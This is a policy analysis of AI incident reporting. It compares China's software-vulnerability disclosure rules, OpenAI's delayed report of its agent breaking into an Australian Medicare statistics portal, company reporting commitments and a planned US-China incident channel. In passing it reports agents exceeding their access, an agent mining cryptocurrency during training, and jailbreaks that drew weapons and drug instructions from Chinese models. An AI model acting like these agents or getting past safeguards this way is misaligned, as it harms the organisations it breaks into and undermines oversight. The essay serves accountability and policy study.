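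China's Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers networks and requires the authorities to keep the person's identity confidential. The Interim Measures give users a right to complain but do not mention employees. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no clear whistleblowing channel at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). A written whistleblowing policy is not enough by itself, either. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's was reasonable on paper but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

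### China's rules on software vulnerabilities

China already requires companies to report one kind of technical danger, software vulnerabilities, to the government before anyone is harmed. Under regulations that took effect in September 2021, a company doing business in China must tell the industry ministry (MIIT) about a flaw that attackers can exploit within 48 hours of discovering it. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso 2023) gives the most detailed account of what happens after a company reports. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a repair is available unless they coordinate with the ministry and the product's owner. They also may not exaggerate the flaw's severity or release code that shows how to exploit it.

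In December 2021, according to a ZDNet story that Cary and Del Rosso cite, Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud to punish it for not reporting a flaw in Log4j, a program that servers around the world use to keep logs. Log4j was not Alibaba's product, so Cary and Del Rosso infer that companies must also report flaws they find in other people's software.

The reports can travel a long way inside the Chinese state:

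1. The company reports the flaw to MIIT.
2. MIIT must share it with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT, the national emergency team.
3. CNCERT runs its own vulnerability database and gives partner organizations access to the reports in it.
4. These partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a military contractor that has been linked to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem.

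This shows who can obtain the reports, but not that a particular report led to an attack. Other sources go further. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, states that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. In 2022, Microsoft observed that Chinese hacking groups were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws and called this a "likely" result of the regulations. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took Microsoft's report as a sign that fears of China stockpiling vulnerabilities had likely come true. Cary and Del Rosso are more cautious, noting that less than a year of data is not enough to establish a trend.

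The Chinese government says the regulations are meant to get flaws repaired and reduce security risks, and it routinely denies hacking other countries. The defensive explanation has some merit. MIIT's system includes a team that helps developers of mobile apps repair flaws. If Chinese security companies can read all the reports, which Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm, they can also learn to detect attacks before a repair exists. American agencies keep some flaws secret too, though Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes a US review process that generally favors disclosure.

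Still, the manufacturers who could repair the flaws do not always seem to hear about them. CNCERT's public database of flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, listed a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso reason that if MIIT had been telling the manufacturers, they would have made repairs and CNCERT could have published the flaws. At least one foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it was reporting flaws in its products to MIIT but receiving no reports of flaws that others had found in them.

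That loss also matters outside China. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) reports that Chinese researchers dominated the programs in which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws.

### How far the precedent applies to AI

The vulnerability rules show that China can require companies to report a danger quickly, even if it has not hurt anyone. The duty begins when a company finds a flaw, whether or not there has been an attack or any unlawful content. A similar duty for AI would have covered the case of ROME, an agent that mined cryptocurrency during training. The Alibaba Cloud case suggests that regulators would enforce such a duty against a company important to them.

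It is less certain that AI reports would also reach the security services. Spies value software flaws because they can use them to break into other people's computers, and a record of a model lying to its developers has no such use. But an intelligence service would be very interested to learn that a model can write working attack code, or which prompt gets it past its safeguards. The risk of misuse is therefore greatest for reports of dangerous capabilities. Companies that sell abroad might hesitate to file them, since foreign customers may object to a supplier that gives the Chinese state instructions for breaking its product.

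Outsiders also can't learn much from the precedent about how honestly companies report, because they see only the flaws that Chinese databases publish and don't know how many others companies found but never reported. AI developers could withhold reports even more easily, because engineers can usually agree on whether a program has a security flaw but may disagree for weeks about whether an agent deceived anyone.

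### National priorities and fast action

China Media Project doubts that China's leaders would put safety first if it conflicted with growth or national strategy. Alex Colville points out in an article for the project that provincial governments have often ignored safety rules when the central government was demanding something else. They neglected environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s, and basic safety protocols during the zero-Covid campaign, sometimes with fatal results. In 2025, the central government set a target for AI to reach 70% penetration of the economy and society by 2027.

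Incident reporting has a serious problem because most network operators send their first report to a provincial cyberspace office, where officials may have spent years attracting the company that is now reporting a failure. These officials must pass a more serious incident upward within an hour, but they can avoid the deadline by grading it lower.

Colville's other evidence is less relevant to reporting. He got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for making anthrax and fentanyl by using a jailbreak that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI had closed that loophole, and it terminated the project's accounts after a single attempt. The test shows that strict regulation had not given the two Chinese models strong safeguards. Both are now old, but Mindgard's results with Moonshot's Kimi models suggest that the weakness persists.

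One of his examples suggests that failures can become known even when a company does not report them candidly. When a self-driving test car hit two pedestrians in a city in Hunan, Chinese business media covered the crash and found an earlier collision involving the same company. But unlike a street accident, a model gaming its tests in a laboratory usually has no witnesses.

The Chinese government can act quickly on the failures it learns about. Regulators restricted OpenClaw in government agencies and state-owned companies soon after it spread, and the state can order a cloud provider to cut off a model without waiting for a court or a new law. This speed helps contain a failure, but regulators cannot act quickly on one that a company has kept to itself or provincial officials have played down.

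### OpenAI's delay over the Medicare breach

Western companies do not always report promptly either. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into another's statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and messages to reconstruct what followed.

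| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of past agent runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| September 11 | Agency staff see the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check |
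| September 14 | The agency's security team starts checking whether the flaw is real |
| About September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least four weeks before telling anyone in the Australian government. It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing on October 6. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information," according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent the email.

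His explanation is believable, and it is also a good argument for deadlines, because an honest company can always find another fact to check. China's cybersecurity incident measures address this by letting companies file a short first report and provide the rest later. But those measures would not have required a Chinese developer to report a breach of somebody else's portal. California's SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report either, since nobody was hurt.

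Services Australia was slow as well. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the agency took five days to tell the Australian Cyber Security Centre, and that the minister responsible admitted the inbox received hoaxes. On paper, Chinese officials would have had to move much faster, because a central government body must report an incident that meets the thresholds within two hours. A named office with staff on duty would have helped more in Australia than a stricter penalty for OpenAI.

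On September 16, six days after its email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, along with six reports. None of the reports appears to cover the Medicare case. Under the framework, a case that affects another organization goes on a "Slow Track," and OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Publication can reasonably wait while the other organization repairs a flaw, but that is no reason to delay telling the organization privately.

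OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and that Kwon said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Australia is considering such a rule. OpenAI deserves credit for searching for incidents that embarrass it, but it started only after the Hugging Face attack had become public.

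### What companies have committed to report

The Future of Life Institute compared nine companies using evidence up to June 3, 2026, before the breaches at Medicare and Hugging Face. The table shows what it found about their commitments to notify governments.

| Company | Commitment or rule that the institute lists |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A procedure for identifying incidents and reporting them within the deadlines of California and EU law |
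| OpenAI | No written requirement to notify any outside body |
| Google DeepMind | Aims to share information with authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |
| Meta | Summaries of the risks of internal use, sent to authorities "as appropriate" |
| xAI, Mistral | Nothing found |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | China's rules on unlawful and synthetic content |

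OpenAI's entry comes from its own answer to the institute's survey. The answer describes the company's internal policy, but OpenAI already had reporting duties under California and EU law. For the three Chinese companies, the institute lists legal duties but no promises of their own, and it notes that these duties are not directly tied to catastrophic risks.

The difference between countries is smaller than this suggests. On information sharing, a broader category that includes incident reporting, the three Chinese companies received a D or D-, but so did xAI in the United States and Mistral in France. Z.ai also seems better prepared than the table implies. In a survey for an earlier edition, it told the Future of Life Institute that it had an emergency plan for AI safety incidents, had held at least one full drill in the past year, and had a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies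 about specific risks such as biology or cybersecurity. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked these claims, but if they are accurate, a Chinese developer already has a way to report a dangerous capability quickly, even though the content rules do not require it to do so.

Companies also share some information with one another. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum said in February 2026 that members had done so, but it didn't specify which companies or what kinds of incident. The institute lists no similar arrangement for the Chinese companies. It also cites a 2025 Reuters report that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval, so the public is less likely to hear about a failure from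 the company itself.

### Whether foreign governments would hear of a Chinese failure

If a Chinese company's agent broke into a hospital in another country, none of the Chinese rules covered here would require the company to tell that country's government. A company with models on the EU market might have to tell the AI Office, but most governments would depend on the victim noticing the break-in. A reporting duty modeled on the vulnerability rules could make things worse. Recorded Future notes that those rules prohibit disclosing flaws to foreign entities, although they allow disclosure to the maker of the affected product.

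The main attempt to close this gap is a channel between the United States and China. The two governments made little progress at talks in Switzerland in 2024. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Information released about Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026 alarmed both governments. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20 and left chip export controls out of the proposal.

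Five days later, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to hold regular talks and establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." SI stands for "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one refers to "AI incidents." The difference in names probably matters little, but neither statement defines an incident.

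Officials have given a few hints about what the channel would cover. Before the summit, Bessent mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the news site Arab48. In November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described a direct channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, and said he expected them to exchange good practices for testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

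Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" would be positive but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, from the Czech outlet iDNES.cz. By early December there was no public sign that the channel was operating.

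Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed somewhat about when the two governments would use the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. The Medicare breach and many early warnings would fit Triolo's description but not Chan's.

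Triolo also points out that both governments would first need domestic rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents, and neither is close to having them. California's emergency office may pass a report to the federal government but does not have to, and California would not have required a report for most of the failures described here. The Chinese government cannot warn Washington about an agent like ROME if nobody has reported it to Beijing. Until that changes, the channel may be most useful to the country that suffers an attack, which could ask the other government to find out whose agent is responsible and have it stopped.

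Even exchanging alerts requires some trust. If an AI agent broke into a system through an unknown software flaw, a useful alert would have to describe the flaw so that the other side could look for it elsewhere. American officials who have read about where China's vulnerability reports go may prefer to leave out that description, and Chinese officials have their own reasons to be wary of American intelligence agencies. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.
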